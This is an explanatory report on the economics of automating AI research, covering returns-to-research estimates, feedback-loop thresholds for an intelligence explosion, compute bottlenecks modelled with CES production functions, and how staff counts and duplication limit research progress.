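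A forecaster needs only the ratio of the exponents if effort keeps growing steadily, but needs their separate values if effort changes abruptly. A fourfold jump in effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 0.5 and quadruples it if λ is 1, and we can't determine which to expect from smooth historical data. This is a problem for forecasting the effects of automated research, which many people expect to cause such a jump.

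Chess provides a rare case in which effort and results did not move together so closely. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose contributors test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as the measure of effort and converted the program's rating gains into savings of computing time. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives returns of 2.4. The full statistical fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and returns of only 0.83. The shortcut therefore overstated the returns almost threefold, because it assumes steady growth and Stockfish's history was far from steady. (Efficiency leapt in 2020, when the program began to use a small neural network to evaluate positions.)

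Even the better estimate may be misleading. If volunteers run more tests when a line of work looks promising, the tests will appear to cause progress that would have happened anyway.

| Field | Estimated returns to research | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, assuming λ is positive |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
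| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The ranges for the last four fields cover the middle 90% of the estimates. For each of these fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with broad assumptions, under which the returns could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.03 to 38, and updated them on that single observation. This narrowed the range a great deal, but they could not use it to test whether the Jones equation describes these fields.

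Still, most estimates for software are above 1, while the estimate for the US economy is far below 1. This difference matters once AI systems contribute to research.

### Adding AI to the research effort

Suppose a laboratory keeps its staff and its compute fixed and uses its own AI systems for research. More efficient algorithms make the systems more capable, and more capable systems add to the research effort. Economists describe each link with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Let q be the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and p the elasticity of research effort to capability. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises research effort by p × q percent, so R is proportional to A^(pq). Putting this into the growth equation gives:

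g_A = constant × A^(λpq − β)

If the exponent λpq − β is positive, growth gets faster as efficiency rises, although nobody has added people or chips. This is self-sustaining acceleration. Dividing through by β turns the condition into a product of three factors:

(λ / β) × p × q > 1

The predicted pace depends on the product of three factors: the returns to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency. If the product is 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If it is less than 1, growth gradually slows unless the laboratory adds staff or compute.

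Full automation of research is not enough to meet the condition for an intelligence explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines improve. This corrects the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off such an explosion. Full automation is also not strictly necessary, since systems that do only part of the work could meet the condition if each gain in capability added enough to the research effort.

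### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimated two of the three factors and worked out how large the remaining one, p, would have to be.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the returns to research at 1 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For efficiency, they used the standard figure of 3x a year. For effort, they averaged the growth of its components, weighting each by its share of research spending. They reasoned that a company trying to spend its money well buys more of each input until an extra dollar on any of them brings the same benefit, so each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2x to 3x a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3x. There were no public figures for the compute that laboratories spend on running AI for research, so they assumed that effort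 as a whole grew 3x a year.

They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how capability responds to efficiency. Across models, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute is associated with about 6.5 more ECI points, so ten times the compute corresponds to about 15 more points. They assumed that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute, which is doubtful if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

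The threshold follows from these two numbers:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research as a whole about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's first coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4x. If that fourfold gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point multiplies productivity by 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, a 9% increase.

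On these figures, the feedback loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. The 9% estimate is rough and probably too high as an average. The staff were judging their own productivity and describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Labour is also only one part of research effort. If it accounts for half, a fourfold gain in labour doubles total effort, and each ECI point adds only about 4%.

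The threshold itself is no firmer, because it changes with the growth rates that go into it:

| Annual growth in efficiency | Annual growth in effort | Returns to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3x | 2x | 1.6 | 10% |
| 10x | 3x | 2.1 | 7% |
| 1.6x | 3x | 0.4 | 36% |

The 10x in the third row is Anson Ho's best guess for the whole of training, and it would put the threshold below 9%. The last row uses the rate of progress at a fixed model size, which has a good argument behind it because the condition holds compute fixed. If dividing growth rates overstates the returns for AI as badly as it did for chess, the threshold is about 45%. So the same 9% is either enough for self-sustaining acceleration or far too little, depending on which defensible inputs are used.

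Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response of research effort to capability is probably rising. They cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

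A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress greatly while laboratories keep adding people and chips. If the product of the three factors is s, steady growth in the model is 1 / (1 − s) times what it would be without the feedback. The baseline figures give an s of about 0.56, which would eventually make growth more than twice as fast. AI could therefore be accelerating research substantially in 2026 even if that acceleration is not self-sustaining.

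### After full automation

Other models start from the point where AI systems can do all the research. If chips are fixed and algorithms become twice as efficient to run, a company can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in proportion to efficiency, so p × q equals 1 and progress accelerates if the returns to research exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues assumed returns of exactly 1, which would keep progress at a constant pace after full automation.

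Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the two outcomes with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

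Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, where r is the returns to research. Eth and Davidson imagine that software is doubling every month when full automation arrives. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time, and the doubling time falls from a month to five days within five doublings.

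Eth and Davidson first put r between 1 and 4. They started from the estimates for computer vision and other fields and raised them, because those estimates leave out improvements after pretraining and new abilities that efficiency doesn't capture. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for testing ideas. These large adjustments are mostly judgement, and the revised range includes both a rapid fizzle and an explosion.

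Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the process in more detail. The simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8 times, because the AI researchers would duplicate some of one another's work and would have no more compute for experiments than the humans had.

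After this initial speed-up, r determines whether the pace rises or falls. Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assume that software efficiency has a limit, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its starting level. Each doubling of efficiency lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches zero at the limit.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. Software alone produced more than three years' worth of AI progress within one year in about 60% of runs, and more than ten years' worth in about 20%. A year's worth here means a year of progress at the recent pace, from software and compute together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to each, so matching three years of overall progress with software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

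Much of this result comes from the initial speed-up, whether or not self-sustaining acceleration follows. In a run that starts with r at 1.2 and a limit ten orders of magnitude away, r falls to 1 and progress stops accelerating by the time software has become about 46 times as efficient. Progress is still very fast at that point, and most of the distance to the limit remains. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and describe the distance to the limit as a massive uncertainty. They estimated that software could improve by about four orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a human, and largely guessed how much further it could go.

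### Feedback through other industries and the economy

Both Forethought models hold the stock of chips fixed, although better AI could help engineers design chips and would earn money to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds these effects. In its model, discoveries in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in every sector.

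Sectors whose technologies speed up each other's research can accelerate together even if none could alone. The model uses a table of elasticities, which give the percentage change in each sector's rate of discovery from a 1% improvement in each sector's technology. Growth accelerates when the table's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the feedback loops, exceeds 1. With two sectors whose own loops are each weaker than 1, this happens when the product of the two cross-effects exceeds the product of the loops' shortfalls from 1. For example, if the software loop has a strength of 0.8 and the hardware loop 0.5, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.5, and their product is 0.1. If a 1% improvement in either technology also raises the rate of discovery in the other sector by 0.4%, the product of the cross-effects is 0.16, so growth accelerates.

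Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation in which AI does all the research on software and 5% of the research in other sectors. Growth in the model became infinite within six years, a result called a singularity. Real growth cannot become infinite, so the result is best read as a sign that, once AI does all software research, modest automation of other research can be enough to make growth explosive. They also found that bottlenecks did not prevent the singularity, provided that AI took over new tasks quickly enough.

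The economic loop can also operate within a single company. Better models bring in more revenue, the company buys more chips, and it uses the chips to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening, but they expect economic loops to act more slowly than the loop through algorithms. Their calibration leaves out economic loops, so the 15% threshold applies to progress without any extra compute. With economic feedback, the required response would be smaller.

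### Why a burst of progress can stall

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can hold for a while and then fail, because the elasticities change as research advances.

AI may improve some parts of training much more than others, which limits the overall gain. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on a process that AI can optimize and half on one that it can't. If AI makes the first half 100 times as efficient, the whole run still needs 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the original compute, so it becomes only about twice as efficient. Further work on that half would save almost no additional compute. Gains are also limited when a process has little room for improvement. For example, software can't keep a chip busy more than 100% of the time.

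The NanoGPT speedrun provides some evidence of this. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found improvements cheaply at first but plateaued after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors' returns declined more slowly. AI probably helps most on tasks like this, which have a clear score. An acceleration might therefore be confined to optimization, coding and mathematics, with little effect on work whose results are harder to check.

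Another reason is that a larger research force may not be able to work in parallel. With λ at 0.5, a millionfold increase in effort makes progress 1,000 times as fast, which would shorten an efficiency doubling time of 7.6 months to five and a half hours. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a constant λ cannot be right for such large jumps. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test one change before they know what to do next. In AI research, some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers need some way to avoid pursuing the same ideas.

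Trammell adds to the standard models a limit on how much effort researchers can use at once, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard models are right. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period to find when adding more stops helping.

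AI systems doing research might be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Scale dependence could also stop capability from improving when compute is fixed, even if research continues, because a laboratory may discover methods that work well only in training runs larger than its chips allow. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work better at the existing scale, and might find them.

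If each generation of AI must train for months before it can help build the next, training time also limits how fast the loop can run. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still increase the run's effective compute tenfold. Capability would grow less per generation, but there would be more generations per year, so they expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

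## How far does compute for experiments limit the pace?

Many forecasts of automated research hold a laboratory's chips fixed while the number of AI researchers multiplies. These forecasts depend on how much the researchers could achieve without more compute for experiments. If good ideas are scarce, a laboratory with a million AI researchers could advance very quickly on the chips it has. If ideas are plentiful but the compute to test them is scarce, most of those researchers would be waiting for chips.

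### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, using financial figures that OpenAI had shown investors and the press had reported. The figures were $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training, so Epoch added the two, for a total of $5 billion.

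Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training run for each released model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Epoch's central estimate for all the models combined was about $500 million, or 10% of the total. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

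Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. They converted the training compute of each company's models into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the assumed chips takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Final training runs made up 12.3% of research compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of its training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

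These percentages are shares of spending. Chips sit idle during debugging and between tests, so a dollar buys less calculation in experiments than in a final run, and final runs would take a larger share of the FLOP than of the money. Some of the remaining money also paid for things other than experiments, such as generating training data.

Two open projects measured their compute directly. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that development took 82.2% of the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final training used less than 4% of the compute behind Moshi, a speech model, and 15% of the compute behind the language model at its core.

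| Developer or project | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 10% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 23% |
| Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours | 18% |
| Moshi | about 3.4 million chip-hours | under 4% |

The OpenAI figures are already old. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a projected $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Some of that compute now runs coding models that help with research, which was probably a minor use in 2024.

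Research compute also costs more than staff. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, compared with $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except inference. At MiniMax and Z.ai, research compute cost two and a half to three times as much as staff.

### Why experiments cost so much

A laboratory does its final training run once, but it has to test many ideas, most of them more than once. Suppose it tests 500 ideas on small models, running each test three times with different settings, and each run uses a thousandth of the final run's compute. Together, these tests use 1.5 times as much compute as the final run. If the laboratory then tests the best 50 ideas twice each, at a hundredth of the final run's compute per test, and the best ten once each at a tenth, it uses another two final runs' worth. The final run is then only 22% of the total, even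 though no single experiment used more than a tenth as much compute.

The laboratory could save money by testing ideas only on small models, but it would then adopt some that fail at larger scale, as hyper-connections did at first, and reject others that would have worked.

Training a model in several stages increases the compute needed for experiments. For Olmo 3, development took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining and more than 91% in every later stage. It took 97.5% in the stage where the team worked out the best mixture of data. Morrison and colleagues explain that each stage has its own settings and data to choose, so a model trained only by pretraining needs one major cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 needed at least six. In their previous report, on models that relied mainly on pretraining, development took about half of all compute.

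Some compute produces no useful result. Failed experiments used 10% of Moshi's compute, and short runs to find bugs used 3.9%, about as much as training the final model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) points out that published reports describe what worked and leave out the debugging and the sudden jumps in loss. An outsider who reads only the finished paper will therefore underestimate how much compute the work took.

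### Waiting for results

When the result of one experiment determines what to try next, the experiments have to run one after another. Ten such experiments of two weeks each take 20 weeks. With a hundred times as many chips, a laboratory could run a hundred such series at once, but it would finish each series sooner only if it could shorten the individual experiments. Spreading an experiment over more chips shortens it up to a point, but GPT-4.5's final training run still took three months or more on tens of thousands of chips.

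Reinforcement learning also causes delays, because the model has to write out its attempts at each problem before it can learn from them. In training the reasoning version of Olmo 3, these attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time while waiting for them. More chips can produce more attempts at once, but the model still writes each attempt one token at a time.

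The AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed expected that the time needed to run experiments would limit progress even if AI supplied abundant labour. Forethought suggests that better algorithms could shorten this time, as they could for training runs, unless laboratories use the gains to run more ambitious experiments.

### A formula for replacing compute with labour

Economists often describe how far one input can replace another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Let K be experimental compute and L research labour, human or AI, both set to 1 at today's level. The pace of research, Y, is then

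Y = (α K^ρ + (1 − α) L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α is the percentage by which 1% more compute raises the pace at the starting point. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily compute and labour replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on the pace however much labour a laboratory adds. Many studies instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative.

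Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through an argument that Epoch had made using a ρ of −0.4, a value that comes from a study of US manufacturing. With equal weights and K fixed at 1, L^(−0.4) shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.4) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

Unlimited AI researchers could therefore make research at most 5.7 times as fast. The table shows how the pace depends on ρ when compute is fixed and the weights are equal.

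| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.4x | 2.8x | 3.2x |
| 100x | 3.9x | 6.0x | 10x |
| 1,000x | 4.9x | 10x | 32x |
| 100,000x | 5.5x | 20x | 316x |
| Unlimited | 5.7x | 32x | unlimited |

At a ρ of zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. More labour can then raise research output without limit, but fixed compute still slows the growth. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending, which leaves labour a weight of one-third. If only AI labour grows, the returns to research that determine whether acceleration can sustain itself are a third of the usual estimate, which brings all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1, the threshold for acceleration.

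Davidson thinks a ρ of −0.4 is much too pessimistic for AI. Estimates from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2x and 100x. But they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Abundant AI labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software, and Davidson thinks a washing machine factory offers few similar opportunities. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible, and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

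On that view, compute would matter little at first but become very important later. Even so, at 1,000 times today's labour, a ρ of 0 already gives three times the pace of a ρ of −0.2. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. The researchers in Forethought's interviews guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, a range too wide to favour either of the negative ρ values in the table.

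*TasteVal* (2026), which measures how efficiently AI systems use experimental compute, includes a small direct test of whether more thinking can replace experiments. In one version, Claude Opus 5.0 was not allowed to idle during an experiment until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens. This made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version at its maximum reasoning setting, and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved compute efficiency.

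### Conflicting estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises its costs, its ratio of compute to labour depends on their relative price:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and σ is 1, the company uses ten times as much compute per employee, and the share of its budget spent on compute stays the same. If σ is above 1, that share rises.

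Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from cloud rental rates. They had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they set it at a third of training compute throughout, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour and compute strong substitutes, with no ceiling on the pace. Their second specification treated the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models as the input that matters, measured as research compute divided by training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero,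 and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory uses 380 times as much compute per employee, and its largest training runs grow 1,000-fold. Measured in raw compute, σ is ln 380 / ln 10, or about 2.6. But a frontier-sized experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory can run 0.38 times as many per employee. Measured in these experiments, σ is ln 0.38 / ln 0.01, or about 0.2, which suggests that little else could replace them.

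The two estimates have very different implications for full automation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion on fixed chips requires returns to research above 1, as in the simpler models. If σ is below 1, it requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as efficiency improves. If β were negative, a fixed team of humans could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

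Neither estimate is solid, although the pattern held without the 2024 data and with DeepMind's data alone. Whitfill has pointed out that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the effective price of compute fell faster than rental rates did. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, the first estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. With equal weights, 0.89 corresponds to a ceiling of roughly 300x, but a σ of 1, which implies no ceiling, is about one standard error away.

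The second estimate is even weaker because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once the statistical fit accounts for training compute, prices can explain only changes in headcount, and the result contains almost no information about how many experiments laboratories chose to run. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio of research compute to training compute has changed over time.

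The share of compute that goes to development rather than final training runs has probably grown. In the earlier of two reports on Olmo models, development used about as much compute as the final runs, and in the later one it used more than four times as much. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings on substitution between compute and labor as inconclusive.

### Must experiments grow with the frontier?

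If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Davidson concludes that the number of experiments, which he considers the true input, would grow along with AI labour during an intelligence explosion. A sceptic can reply that researchers learn little about next year's models from experiments on models of last year's capability, and that they need experiments using, say, 1% as much compute as their laboratory's largest run. A laboratory with 100 units of compute whose largest run takes 20 can run 500 of these. Better algorithms do not change that number, because they make the large run and the small ones more effective by the same factor.

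The scale dependence of past progress supports the sceptic. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further improvements in A don't increase capability until the laboratory gets more compute. Researchers would struggle to discover the value of such improvements with small experiments.

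Davidson's strongest reply to the argument that algorithmic progress requires near-frontier experiments is that the world's capacity to run them has fallen significantly. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

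This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck. The number of researchers rose over the same period and may have made up for some of the loss, and growth in compute may also have helped. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that past estimates may credit software with gains that rising compute produced or made possible.

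The dispute therefore depends largely on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size is as informative as a full-sized one, a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their equation but treat it as constant, so it does not change the conditions for an explosion. If AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments would rise even with fixed chips and ever-larger models, and compute would limit progress less. Laboratories might also pursue improvements that need little compute to test, such as better software around an existing model.

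### The choice of starting point

The ceiling of 5.7x assumes that labour and compute have equal weight today. With ρ still at −0.4, the ceiling is 2.8x if compute has a weight of two-thirds and 15.6x if it has a weight of one-third.

A commenter on Davidson's post argues that this makes such ceilings almost arbitrary. For a company with today's chips and a single, slow researcher, the same formula with equal weights would imply that extra labour could never make research more than about six times as fast. That conclusion would be false, because real laboratories are far more than six times as fast as one slow researcher.

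A defender of the formula can answer that equal weights would be wrong for that company. One person could not use all those chips, so more compute would be almost worthless there. Its weight would be close to zero, which would make the ceiling very high. Today's laboratories spend enormous sums on both talent and chips, which suggests that neither is close to worthless to them. Their budgets are consistent with a compute weight between a half and two-thirds.

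This answers the thought experiment, but the field's history is harder to explain. The commenter estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour grew by three or four. If the weights are equal now and ρ is −0.4, the weight of compute was about 97.5% when each researcher had one ten-thousandth as much compute. Hiring 1% more researchers would then have sped up progress by only 0.025%. It is hard to believe that extra researchers added so little in 2012. A negative ρ also implies that laboratories should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share has grown.

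These are good reasons to reject a ρ of −0.4 for raw compute. They do not apply to the version of the formula that uses near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude. But that version implies that a laboratory with OpenAI's chips but staff who think a tenth as fast would get almost no benefit from more compute. This seems doubtful, because the laboratory could at least have a program try out model designs automatically.

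### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should now run experiments. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much the software improves under each budget. Random allocation matters because a laboratory normally gives more compute to the teams with the most promising ideas, which makes compute look more productive than it is. They also propose testing how often algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, compute is probably less of a bottleneck.

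Cunningham and colleagues would ideally randomly vary both labour and compute across teams in a laboratory, but this would be expensive. They suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

It would be hard to distinguish the relevant values of ρ with the survey. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research 1.38 times if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41 times if ρ is 0, and no manager can judge that difference. With 100 times the labour, the speedups are 3.9 and 10 times. Besides costing less, experiments with AI agents would therefore make these values easier to distinguish, because a laboratory can multiply its agents a hundredfold but not its researchers.

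A short trial might still overstate the bottleneck. Davidson cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that labour and capital replace each other poorly at first, but much better once people have reorganised production around the new mix. A team that suddenly receives a thousand agents may waste most of them for the first month. A trial would have to run long enough to include this adjustment, which fast-thinking AI researchers might make in days or weeks.

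The question of near-frontier experiments is the hardest to test. Ho and Whitfill note that testing whether an algorithm works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

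## How much do the number and judgement of researchers matter?

A laboratory that can't get more chips for experiments can still hire more people or get better at choosing which experiments to run. Many growth models include a growth rate for staff but leave out improvements in choosing experiments.

### Counting researchers

Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, estimated that OpenAI had about 7,400 employees and was growing 2x a year, Anthropic had about 2,300 and was growing 2.4x, and Google DeepMind had about 6,700 and was growing 1.4x. Small companies can grow faster. The Information reported that Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 within a year. By September 30, 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which is 2.3 times Heninger's figure from about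 a year earlier.

Even these totals are uncertain. Heninger relied largely on market research firms, which don't publish their methods. Since the end of 2023, the firms' counts for OpenAI have been about twice those in the press. Using press reports instead lowers OpenAI's growth to 1.7x a year and raises Anthropic's to 3x. Epoch AI, which collects the press figures, warns against comparing companies too closely. Epoch tries to leave out part-time contractors, and its counts include OpenAI's support staff but may omit people who do the same jobs at Google.

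A bigger problem for forecasters is that most new employees may not do research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12% of open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, respectively. These are not shares of actual hiring, because one advertisement can lead to several hires or none. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, including 400 researchers, and hires another 1,000, 12% of them researchers. Its headcount doubles, but its research staff grows by only 30%.

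This affects the growth models. Suppose that experimental compute has a weight of two-thirds in research effort and grows 3.3x a year. If research labour grows 2.5x a year, effort grows about 3x. If labour grows only 1.3x, effort grows about 2.4x. With algorithmic efficiency growing 3x a year, the estimated returns to research would be about 1 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. A forecaster who uses total headcount could therefore underestimate how much extra research effort achieves.

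Using headcount also assumes that all researchers are equally productive. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR (2026) found that the top 10 of 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the total speedup. On average, each of the ten contributed about 25 times as much as each of the others. Some of that difference presumably reflects how much time each contributor spent on the contest.

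### Why twice the people rarely give twice the progress

Extra researchers help only to the extent that they do different work. Trammell points out that a second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first paper. Manufacturing is different, since a company can double its output by building a second, identical factory.

Suppose that 100 researchers each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random and test it. On average they will test 63 different ideas, because many will pick an idea that someone else also picked. With 200 researchers the average rises to 87, an increase of 37% for twice the labour. The researchers could avoid this duplication by agreeing on who does what, but coordination takes time. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 20 has 190.

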